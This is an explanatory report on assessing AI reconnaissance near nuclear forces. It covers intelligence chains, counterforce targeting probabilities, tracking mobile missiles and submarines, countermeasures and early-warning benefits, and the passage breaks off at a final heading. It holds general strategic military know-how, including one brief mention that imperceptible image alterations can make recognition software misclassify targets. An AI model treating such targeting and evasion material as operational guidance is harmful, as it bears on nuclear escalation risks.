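# Cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment before deploying AI in military reconnaissance near nuclear forces

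## What is AI reconnaissance, and why assess it before it is used near nuclear forces?

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and analysis of information about an adversary's forces, from satellites, aircraft, drones, ships, underwater sensors and intercepted signals. Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, largely because their sensors produce more data than human analysts can review. Most of the targets are conventional, such as tanks, airfields and supply depots. But software that can find a tank transporter in a satellite image can, with some retraining, find a truck that carries a nuclear missile, and the state that owns the truck knows this. If that state believes an adversary could find and destroy its nuclear weapons, it may build more of them, keep them on higher alert or plan to use them early. Some researchers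 therefore want governments to assess the likely benefits and risks of such tools before deploying them.

### From sensor to commander

In a hypothetical reconnaissance mission, a radar satellite passes over the base of a brigade that moves its missile launchers by truck. A ground station turns the radar returns into an image. An image analyst counts the vehicles, compares the count with last week's and reports that eight of the twelve launchers are gone. A second analyst checks that report against intercepted radio traffic and drone video from a nearby road. An intelligence officer summarizes the findings in one paragraph for the commander, who then decides whether to send another drone, put friendly forces on alert or wait.

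AI can be used at nearly every link in this chain. Much of it is machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. An image-recognition model trained on thousands of labelled pictures draws boxes around probable launchers, and the analyst checks the boxes instead of searching the whole frame. Software can also do some of the second analyst's work, which specialists call data fusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent research body, points out that machine learning can find correlations across large and very mixed sets of intelligence data. The report also foresees drones that process data on board and recognise unusual movements of troops or weapons on their own. Such drones have autonomy, the ability to carry out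 a task without human input. They can plan their own routes and keep going when jamming cuts their radio links. They can also stay out longer than crewed aircraft, and a state can deploy many of them if they are cheap.

A language model can draft the officer's paragraph at the end of the chain. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warn that the phrasing and format of such text could shape leaders' choices even where the software recommends nothing. They also distinguish puzzles, which AI solves well, from mysteries, which it does not. Counting the missing launchers is a puzzle, but the commander most needs to know whether they left for an exercise or for a war, which is a mystery.

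Errors also pass along the chain. The software may report something that is not there, such as a timber lorry marked as a launcher (a false positive), or miss something that is (a false negative). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes both errors harder to catch. A long chain probably makes this worse, because a commander who reads only a confidently worded paragraph never sees the uncertain detection in the original image.

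It is hard to establish how much of this already happens. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports because official sources leave so much unclear. Its examples include an AI accelerator from the French company Thales for imagery and reconnaissance on India's Rafale fighters. It also lists sensor pods for the B-52H, a bomber that can carry nuclear weapons, among the US systems that may already use AI.

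### Reconnaissance, early warning and nuclear command

Missile early warning is a narrower and faster job than ISR. Its operators use satellites and radars to detect launches and have minutes to tell leaders whether an attack is under way. ISR runs over hours, months or years, and covers what forces an adversary has, where they are and what they are doing. Both feed into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support decisions on nuclear use and transmit orders.

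States define NC3 differently. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), NC3 in China refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, while the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making and the direction of forces. The paper itself groups ISR with early warning as "strategic warning", one of the areas where AI may enter NC3. A rule that requires an assessment of "AI in nuclear command" might therefore cover the launcher-spotting model in one country but not in another.

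Reconnaissance and early-warning data mix in practice. Analysts may use reconnaissance images to confirm or discredit an early-warning alarm. Outside observers think that China gathers data from several kinds of early-warning radar and satellite at joint theatre command posts, which also handle non-nuclear matters. Boulanin and colleagues accept that the data will mix, but they want early warning kept separate from the systems that launch weapons, with humans as the only link between them. One expert at their workshops wanted the same for ISR, so that the people who run the sensors are never the people who authorise a launch.

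### Why a findable missile is a problem

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. States protect that ability by putting missiles in hardened silos, moving them on trucks or hiding them in submarines. A counterforce attack targets an adversary's military forces, in this context mainly its nuclear forces, to prevent or limit retaliation. Accurate conventional missiles may be enough to destroy some targets, but the attacker still needs reconnaissance to find them.

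When every nuclear-armed state is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, none has much reason to strike first in a crisis or to enlarge its arsenal. Specialists call this condition strategic stability. Crisis stability can improve while arms race stability worsens. If a rival's surveillance improves, for example, a state might build more missiles and feel calmer in a crisis as a result.

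Some states also rely on launch on warning, a posture that allows leaders to launch nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before the warheads land. Russia and the United States keep forces ready for this, although US officials tend to call it "launch under attack". Su and colleagues consider that term misleading because the missiles would leave before any warhead had exploded. US officials have said that China may be moving toward the same posture. Launch on warning leaves very little time to check whether a report is mistaken. A mistaken report is less dangerous in France, which has no launch-on-warning policy, and in states that store warheads apart from their launchers and so need longer to fire.

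Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, bases, missiles or command links by nuclear and conventional forces, so that action against one threatens the other. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI give the example of Russia's Iskander system, whose missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. An armed force that tracks Iskander launchers to win a conventional war is also tracking part of Russia's nuclear force, whether or not it means to. A strike can also leave the defender unsure whether the attack is nuclear. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI in guidance and target recognition, at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

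This does not mean that AI has already made nuclear forces easy to destroy. An attacker would need enough weapons to hit silo fields, airbases and submarines at the same time, and Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term. They are less sure about smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

### Two ways to lose credibility

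Deterrence credibility is how strongly an adversary believes that a state can and would carry out its threat to retaliate. Writers on AI often warn that it could "erode" without saying which state's credibility they mean. The two possibilities call for different remedies.

AI reconnaissance can make the watched state lose confidence in its own forces. That state suspects that its adversary can now find its missiles and no longer fears them. The suspicion can do harm even if it is wrong. SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) presents the view that the technology of the time could not credibly threaten a second strike, but that a state might take destabilising steps merely because it believed otherwise. AI is easy to misjudge in this way because it is software, which nobody can count from a satellite. Stronger states worry too. Su and colleagues cite a 2024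 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that argued for missiles on trucks partly because AI and better sensors might expose US submarines.

In the other, the deploying state makes its own threats less believable or its forces less safe by depending on a tool that fails or that an adversary can manipulate. An adversary might feed the tool false data, or extract sensitive data from the model and use them to locate the deploying state's facilities. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, asks for stricter oversight wherever a system failure could directly affect escalation or deterrence credibility, which can naturally be read to include this second kind of harm.

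Fixing one problem can worsen the other. Thorough testing makes a launcher-spotting model more accurate, which helps the state that relies on it but also gives the owner of the launchers more reason for fear. Assessors who checked only whether the tool works would count the improvement solely as a benefit.

### What "near nuclear forces" can mean

"Near" most obviously means physically near. A participant in SIPRI's workshops imagined Russian underwater sensors detecting an unknown object near Murmansk, a major naval base. In this scenario, Russia puts its naval and aviation forces on high alert, US sensors detect the change, and the United States does the same. The object turns out to be an underwater drone that a non-nuclear US ally lost control of without telling anyone.

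Distance alone is a poor guide, though. The radar satellite in the example above stays hundreds of kilometres from the missile base. An analyst anywhere in the world can run a recognition model over years of archived commercial images and may learn which forest tracks the launchers use most. So "near" also has to cover data about nuclear forces, wherever the data were collected, and systems that serve both nuclear and conventional tasks. The United States, for example, uses its early-warning satellites to detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so new software for the conventional task could affect the nuclear one even if nobody considered nuclear forces when ordering it.

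A rule that used all three meanings would apply to a lot of ordinary military software, while one that used only the physical meaning would miss most of what worries the watched state. Policymakers have to choose which meanings to include before any analysis can start.

### Two kinds of analysis, and when to do them

A risk assessment is a structured account of what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and how uncertain those judgements are. For the launcher-spotting model, the risks would include a false report during a crisis and the adversary discovering that the model exists. The assessment would then estimate the residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards such as a required human check.

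A cost-benefit analysis assesses whether the tool is worth having by comparing all its expected gains and losses with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing. The alternatives here might be more human analysts, or a version of the model that ignores nuclear-capable launchers. A risk assessment alone can't answer this question, because a low-risk tool may be useless, and a risky one may be the best choice available if the armed force would otherwise be guessing. The cost-benefit analysis needs a risk assessment as one of its inputs, along with some way of weighing a small chance of catastrophe against everyday military advantage.

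If the analysis is a precondition for deployment, the tool stays off until somebody with authority has read the findings and accepted the residual risk, and whoever wants to deploy it has to make the case. By the time of a later review, the tool already has users and a budget, so the burden shifts to whoever wants to stop it. Later reviews can draw on evidence from actual use, but near nuclear forces, switching the tool off may not undo the harm. Boulanin and colleagues note that a state cannot tell whether an opponent's air defences run on machine learning or on hand-written rules unless the opponent discloses it. By the same logic, a state that has learned of a tracking tool will struggle to confirm that its owner has given it up.

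Boulanin and colleagues also give a reason to start the assessment well before deployment. They argue that a state could react to the mere belief that a rival plans to build AI into its forces, years before the technology works. An assessment on the eve of deployment would come too late to prevent the damage from that reaction.

### What SIPRI asked for in 2020

Boulanin and colleagues' 2020 report is an early source for the idea that states should assess AI carefully before adopting it. SIPRI's announcement of the report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, gives their view that nuclear-armed states would be "imprudent" to rush AI into military use, especially for purposes related to nuclear weapons. The report itself describes how fear of falling behind could lead a state, especially a technologically weaker one, to lower its safety and reliability standards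 to field a system sooner.

The report's recommendations do not, however, mention cost-benefit analysis or risk assessment. They ask states and experts to raise awareness and "get the risk picture right", to be more open about military AI, to work together on problems such as AI safety, and to discuss limits on AI in the nuclear sphere. Three safeguards stand out in the last group:

- robust testing and evaluation of new AI-based systems;
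- more than one type of sensor for early warning and ISR, with different pattern-recognition algorithms;
- verification of the resulting information by properly trained human operators.

The report comes closest to setting a precondition in the previous chapter, where it advises states to keep machine learning out of the most critical parts of the nuclear architecture, above all command and control, until someone finds reliable ways to test it. It names ISR among the systems where states should prevent immature adoption, but does not make adoption there conditional on reliable testing. Its advice to weigh advantages and disadvantages applies to the choice between risk-reduction measures, such as treaties and unilateral steps, and not to the decision to deploy a given tool.

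Other sources are more explicit. The Federation of American Scientists asks US defence and nuclear agencies for a standard risk assessment framework for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and the upkeep of the warhead stockpile. That framework would cover a reconnaissance model only if NC3 were read broadly. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance technology in crises between nuclear powers, is closer to the subject. Its concluding chapter argues that a balance between risk and benefit "will not happen automatically", which supports weighing the two deliberately but does not settle who should do it or when. Requiring a full cost-benefit analysis before any AI reconnaissance near nuclear forces would therefore go further than any of these texts.

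## How could AI make hidden nuclear forces easier to find?

AI could help an attacker identify missile launchers in images, combine scattered sightings into a track and point sensors at the right stretch of road. It can't clear clouds, make quiet submarines easier to hear or shorten a missile's flight. A disarming attack, which leaves the other side with no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, requires finding, tracking and hitting nearly every weapon at about the same time. Strategists disagree about how close any state is to this ability and how much of the remaining gap AI could close.

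### From detection to confirmed strike

In the earlier example, eight of the missile brigade's twelve launchers have left base. To destroy one, an attacker must first detect it, which requires a sensor to register an object on a road or at the edge of a forest. The attacker must then identify the object as a launcher and not a timber lorry, and track it by keeping an estimate of its position up to date. Somebody must pass that position to whoever aims the weapon, and the weapon must arrive before the launcher has moved out of range of the blast. Finally, the attacker must check whether the launcher was destroyed, because one that survives unnoticed can still fire.

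AI mostly speeds up the middle of this sequence by recognizing objects in images, fusing data and calculating new aim points. Detection first requires the right sensor in the right place, and confirmation requires another look at the target after the strike.

Speed matters because launchers move. Suppose a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and 40 minutes pass between its last sighting and the arrival of a warhead. By then it could be 20 kilometres away, somewhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the delay falls to 10 minutes, the circle shrinks to about 80 square kilometres, a sixteenth of the size. (Real roads and terrain would shrink both.)

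Part of the delay between locating a target and striking it is staff work, which software can cut. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), a history of US efforts to track Soviet nuclear forces, cites a 1988 analysis which found that better procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. Flight time, around half an hour for an intercontinental missile, is harder to cut, and the main way to do so is to fire from closer. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives 10 minutes for a submarine-launched missile that flies 2,000 kilometres on a flattened path.

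### How complete would the attack have to be?

Suppose an attack destroys each of *n* launchers with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, *n*(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *pⁿ*.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
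| 100 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 36% |

A 95% success rate against moving targets would be a remarkable military feat, but an attacker who achieved it would almost certainly fail to disarm a defender with 100 launchers. That rate is also harder to reach than it looks, because *p* is the product of the success rates of six steps. If each step works 99% of the time, the whole sequence works only 94% of the time. Better image recognition raises only one of those rates, and *p* can never exceed the lowest of the others.

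The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. The launchers in a force share training, radio procedures and camouflage, and the attacker looks for all of them with the same satellites and probably the same recognition software, so a trick that hides one launcher may hide forty. Also, if the first explosions give warning, the remaining crews may move or fire.

Correlated errors of this kind make the attacker more likely to destroy every launcher, but also more likely to miss a large number of them. Suppose the attacker's system has a 90% chance of working as designed and destroying each launcher with probability 0.99. In the other 10% of cases, the defender has found a way to fool it, and that probability drops to 0.59. The average probability is still 0.95, so five launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to about 33%, and there is now a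 one-in-ten chance that around 41 survive.

An attacker would struggle to learn in advance which case applied. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that a state may never use all its countermeasures in peacetime, so success in tracking its routine movements would not show how the software would perform in a war.

Not every counterforce plan aims at zero survivors. Long and Green quote an official history of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, that gives the late Cold War goal against Soviet mobile missiles as destroying at least 50–75% of them. A state might accept such a figure if it expected to suffer a nuclear attack anyway and hoped to limit the damage, perhaps by shooting down some of the surviving missiles in flight. It is a poor basis for starting a war. Charles Glaser (2025), in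 *The End of MAD?*, puts the number of weapons that could inflict truly catastrophic damage in the tens or low hundreds. ("MAD" is mutual assured destruction, in which both sides have a devastating second-strike capability.)

### Road-mobile missiles

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two US submarine bases and two bomber bases and found only 64 hours out of 8,760 when a camera could have photographed all four. They conclude that even continuous camera coverage from orbit should not seriously threaten nuclear forces.

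Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's own motion to imitate a much larger antenna, which gives detailed still images, while moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight shift in the frequency of their echoes. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a fleet of 21 large radar satellites for following mobile launchers. The fleet would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and would have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40% of the time.

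Small satellites have since changed the prices. Fetter and Sankaran report that the Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each, although each surveys roughly a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites would have covered. At that ratio, matching the 21 large satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost some $10–21 billion before launch and operation. This estimate is crude because it ignores differences in the ability to detect slow vehicles, but it suggests that money is a smaller obstacle than it was. In *Hide and Seek* (2021), however, Thomas MacDonald simulated radar constellations and attacks that relied on them, and found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

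A missile launcher captured in an image must still be recognised before it can be targeted. Rafael Loss (2019) makes this point in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, discussing a calculation by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. In their scenario, 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, and eight drones could watch about 97% of the road network persistently. The calculation assumes that the attacker recognises everything the sensors capture. AI would do this recognition, but it is hard to train because real launchers appear in few photographs and ordinary trucks appear in millions. If one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, software that never reports a launcher is right 99.9% of the time but finds none of them.

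Radio traffic can also reveal a mobile missile, which seldom travels alone. Long and Green describe a convoy with a command vehicle, a supply vehicle, a fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle, whose crews may all need to talk to each other or to headquarters. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) adds that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew, which creates more radio traffic. Satellites that receive the same transmission can place its source within an area several kilometres across. If analysts can also decode the message, and have learned over months which clearing a code name refers to, they get an exact position. A missile and launcher weighing more than 100 tons can use only certain roads, which narrows the search further. Machine learning is well suited to finding such patterns in years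 of stored signals and images, and this may be AI's largest contribution to locating mobile missiles.

The United States was finding hidden nuclear forces without modern AI in the 1980s, and Long and Green argue that it did so better than most outside experts believed. Their evidence on mobile missiles is suggestive at best. Censors blacked out the two pages on the subject in the NSA's history, and a Russian officer who described US successes against rail-mobile missiles was citing Western press reports. Long and Green argue only that intelligence was a smaller obstacle to a US first strike than assumed. They take no position on whether a strike would have worked at any particular time, though readers sometimes infer more.

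Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about eighty, but a later US Air Force survey could not confirm any of these kills and found that most of the objects hit were probably decoys, tanker trucks or other lookalikes. Long and Green consider the comparison misleading because nobody had mapped Iraq's launch sites beforehand, the aircraft carried conventional weapons, and a Scud is less than half the weight of a large Soviet mobile missile. The Iraqi crews also used landlines and couriers instead of radio. A nuclear-armed state could do the same, but it would have less control over its missiles and would pass on orders more slowly.

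A country could also hide its nuclear forces in many other ways. Fetter and Sankaran list decoys, camouflage, jamming, radar-absorbing materials and very short radio bursts. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried in a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry from the outside. Hundreds of thousands of these lorries used Soviet highways, and even sharper images would not have distinguished the missile carriers from them. AI also helps the hiding side, since generative models could produce fake radio traffic for hundreds of cheap transmitters for each real one.

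Researchers can also make recognition software misclassify an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. An alteration that works against one model often works against others, so a defender could practise on a substitute model without seeing the attacker's software. At a 2020 conference, researchers reported defeating 13 recently proposed methods of protecting software against such alterations.

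MacDonald found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat radar tracking, and therefore thought radar satellites unlikely to upset strategic stability. Li (2007) was more guarded in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*. Li argued that simple countermeasures made it doubtful that a planned US radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed because the US arsenal was so large.

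### Missile submarines

At sea, the record of finding hidden nuclear forces is strong up to about 1970 and steadily weaker after that. The US Navy laid lines of underwater microphones on the seabed that could pick up Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away. The microphones gave a rough position, and a quiet US submarine then followed the Soviet one, sometimes for its whole patrol. According to Long and Green, US submarines trailed their targets so often that they collided with them at least three times in 1970. Even so, an admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled knowing where every Soviet submarine was.

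Two changes made this harder. From the 1970s, Soviet submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. Russia and China use such protected areas, called bastions, today. Submarines also became quieter. Tom Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the acoustic advantage it held over the Soviet Navy. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic.

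In Stefanick's analysis, a searcher whose sensor never fails could find a stationary target in one complete sweep of an area. A moving target may slip into water the searcher has already covered, so one sweep does not guarantee finding it. In the simplest model, the chance of having found it after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time for one sweep. A 95% chance takes three times as long as a sweep, and a 99% chance takes 4.6 times as long. If a sweep takes ten days, the search for a single submarine that makes no effort to evade would take 30 days to reach 95% and 46 days to reach 99%.

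Real sensors also raise false alarms. Sonar software decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine or noise, and submarines are rare. Making the software more sensitive helps it catch faint targets but swamps operators with false alarms. AI might improve this trade-off somewhat. But Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program loses its targets even with unlimited computing power. The remedy is better data, which requires placing more sensors closer to the targets, in waters the other side patrols.

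Underwater drones are the obvious way to get those sensors close, but they would have to keep pace with a nuclear submarine for weeks undetected, and they generally lack the endurance. A group could share the work, but the drones would have to communicate, which could reveal them. Stefanick does not expect drones to be able to trail missile submarines reliably within the next decade or two.

Pimpale is more optimistic about finding submarines from space and expects AI to improve the drones. Satellite radar can detect a submarine's surface wake in some conditions, and laser sensors might detect a submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran make the stronger argument about wakes because they give the sizes involved. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10–20 centimetres, which a radar might pick up if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine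 trying to hide would travel at closer to 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, which leaves nothing on the surface to detect.

New sensors also help the defender, usually sooner than they help the attacker. A state can lay microphones and station drones in its own bastion more easily than an attacker can thousands of kilometres from home. The longer a hunting submarine searches there, the more likely it is to cross one of the defender's sensors. If the defender is three times as likely to find the hunter on a given day as the hunter is to find its target, the defender will find the hunter first three times out of four. A missile submarine can even deliberately lead a pursuer past the sensors.

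Some countries' submarines are still harder to find than others'. US submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. China's have had a worse reputation, and in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, Wu (2011) judged its Type 094 noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. That finding is now old, and Chinese sources cited by Stefanick describe later versions as quieter. A retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding China's missile submarines at the start of a crisis.

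### Does AI remove the last obstacle?

Most of the limits above apply to one kind of sensor at a time, but Paul Bracken (2020) argues in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that sensors should be assessed together. A modern searcher can combine drone video, satellite passes, phone tracking, hacked security cameras and reports from insiders, and each contact, or "touchpoint", adds a little to what the others supply. AI would direct these sensors, pick out targets from their data and link the targets to fast missiles. Bracken expects no breakthrough from any single technology, but he thinks the combination makes a first strike a plausible threat in a way it has not been since the 1980s.

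Using several kinds of sensor makes correlated errors less likely, because a decoy that fools a radar may not fool a phone tracker. But each additional source also brings its own false sightings to reconcile. Bracken also makes a stronger case about the direction of change than about present capability, because the programmes that would show what is possible today are, as Bracken acknowledges, highly secret.

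Loss concludes that AI's contribution to finding hidden nuclear forces is marginal. Some of the reasons given in 2019 are weaker now, especially those about how little software can infer from an image, because image recognition has improved a great deal since. But it is still true that the opponent keeps changing its behaviour to defeat the software, and that nobody can fully test a system for finding nuclear missiles in war without fighting one. Loss adds, however, that a leader who believed a nuclear attack was imminent might not need certainty, and might find an AI-assisted strike "good enough" to limit the damage.

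Glaser's article introduces a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that includes the papers by Stefanick and by Fetter and Sankaran, along with others on mobile missiles, missile defence and nuclear command. Glaser concludes from them that the US has "poor and declining" prospects of limiting the damage from a major power's retaliation. Large arsenals, hidden submarines and ineffective missile defences all favour the retaliating country, and even a small surviving fraction of a large force can do enormous harm. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, researchers on security and technology, expressed a similar view in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, though they worried that AI could still spur arms races.

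The newest challenge to this view concerns cost more than recognition. Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive, and that a country with a large lead in AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. Radar constellations, underwater drones and missile interceptors might then cost less than the missiles they counter. Based on MacDonald's estimate, a tenfold cut would bring the cost of tracking launchers down to tens of billions of dollars, which a rich state could afford.

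But many of the countermeasures are already cheap, and a state that lags in AI can still build decoys, dig tunnels and park its missiles among ordinary lorries. Cheaper satellites also won't help find a submarine by its wake if it leaves none. For the large arsenals of the United States, Russia and China, Glaser's conclusion fits the published evidence better. It is much less clear how well it will hold up against a rival with a decade's lead in AI, because none of these studies tested that case.

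Smaller arsenals are more exposed. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, it has a 36% chance of destroying all of 20 launchers, but less than a 1% chance of destroying all of 100. North Korea is also exposed because it has a small territory, a limited road network and few forces other than land-based missiles. Bracken believes that North Korea and Pakistan have both been slow to recognise the danger. Until recently, experts disagreed about whether even China's arsenal could survive a first strike. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018), some Western scholars and some Chinese strategists thought that a US first strike might destroy China's whole nuclear force, which was then much smaller.

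Even at 36%, the attacker has a 64% chance of facing at least one surviving launcher. Fetter and Sankaran also warn that Russia or China could help North Korea fool US recognition software. Despite these limits, a state that feels exposed may still react. Michael Horowitz (2026) expects states that lack confidence in their second-strike forces to be the most likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

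### What states are known to have built

Public sources do not show that any state operates an AI system that continuously tracks another's nuclear launchers or submarines, but they do show many of the parts. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, used software to find targets in drone video from the conventional campaign in Iraq and Syria, where the enemy had weak air defences. Commercial companies sell radar and camera images of most of the world. According to a Chinese study that Stefanick cites, the United States and Japan have seabed microphones near the Miyako Strait, one of China's main routes to the Pacific. Norway runs an underwater surveillance network near Russia's northern waters. These accounts do not indicate how much AI the underwater networks use.

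The US military has also tested software that looks for early signs of events such as an invasion force gathering at a border, in a series of tests called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The closest known project to the subject here is a US research effort, which Reuters reported in 2018, to train software to spot preparations for missile launches by North Korea and other adversaries, and to track the launchers. Its results are not public. The same year's Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy, committed the country to being able to "locate, track, and target" the mobile systems of regional adversaries.

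There is little newer information. Pimpale reports that the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* cites a February 2026 SIPRI analysis of AI in Chinese warships and of uncrewed systems for surveillance and strike, but this falls short of evidence of a hunt for missile submarines. Bracken thought in 2020 that China was concentrating on ships and aircraft and Russia on disrupting NATO's movements in eastern Europe, while the United States was the one looking for missiles in North Korea and Iran. Laser satellites that sweep the oceans and drone fleets that follow every missile submarine from port are still only proposals.

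## What benefits should the analysis count?

Most supporters of AI reconnaissance expect it to warn leaders earlier, expose false alarms faster, leave more time for decisions, help monitor agreements and keep crews out of danger. They do not want it for disarming strikes. Some also value it because, in a nuclear war, it could find enemy missiles before their crews can fire them.

The benefit of AI reconnaissance is clearest in a crisis. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that software that gives leaders a better view of an adversary's operations could reassure them that no attack is coming. A government that can see the other side's launchers parked at their base has less reason to strike first. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by a US research group and the UK's Alan Turing Institute, adds that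 human analysts are short of time, misread data and sometimes do not know that a useful source exists.

The analysis should include these benefits, but somebody has to measure them, and the evidence for most of them is thin. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The study groups the opportunities they mentioned into three categories: more confidence in warnings; deterrence that withstands attack, with less pressure for an arms race; and better arms control, nonproliferation and threat reduction. It reports the range of their answers, not a consensus. Its clearest measured result, on illicit trade, is in the third category.

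### Minutes and days

Benefits to early warning are best measured in minutes. In an earlier NTI paper, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, Hruby and Miller (2021) estimate that leaders would have about 15 minutes to make a decision in an attack by intercontinental missiles. If analysts needed two minutes to compare satellite and radar data, and software needed ten seconds, leaders would gain nearly two minutes, or about an eighth more time.

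Horowitz and colleagues argue that automating the steps after a decision can also give leaders more time to decide. If orders go out faster, leaders can spend longer weighing ambiguous information before giving them. One of their examples is the agreement after the Cold War to stop aiming US and Russian missiles at each other's territory in peacetime, which was easier to accept because both sides could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. A more alarming example is Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the military leadership was lost. Former Soviet officers said its purpose was to relieve leaders of the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that fewer steps can mean fewer safeguards, and they call many of the possible improvements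 to nuclear command speculative.

In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) warns that states might use faster detection to speed up their responses, which would leave leaders with no more time than before.

Reconnaissance could give hours or days of notice, for example by showing launchers leaving their base. But Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that leaders who receive a warning very early may decide it can wait. An assessor should therefore measure both how much sooner the software gives a warning and how much sooner leaders would act, perhaps in exercises with real officials.

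The same study found in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. Some experts interviewed for it suggested testing models on past surprises, such as Pearl Harbor, using only the information that analysts had at the time. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of Pearl Harbor, so a correct "prediction" would be weak evidence that the model can predict crises. Less famous crises, or ones that began after the model's training ended, would make fairer tests.

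### False alarms

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five US missile launches that had not happened. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds of a real attack were about even and reported a malfunction. Better software might have shown him that the alarm was false. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes a Northrop Grumman project, under way in 2024, to reduce false missile tracks by checking each object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or recognise that a sensor is faulty. These uses are plausible, but Agahi cites no trial results for them.

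The analysis can measure benefit by the number of false alarms that reach senior officers or leaders each year, but only if it holds the rate of missed attacks constant. Otherwise, software that almost never reports an attack would score very well. Nobody can observe the rate of missed attacks because there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so assessors would have to estimate it from test launches and simulations. States may also weigh the two errors differently. According to Horowitz and colleagues, US officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack.

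An assessor should credit a reconnaissance tool only with the alarms it could help resolve in time. A recent image of a base's launchers in their garages would be good evidence against a reported launch from that base. But if the next satellite pass is three hours away, the tool can't help with a decision due in 15 minutes.

### Analysts, treaties and crews

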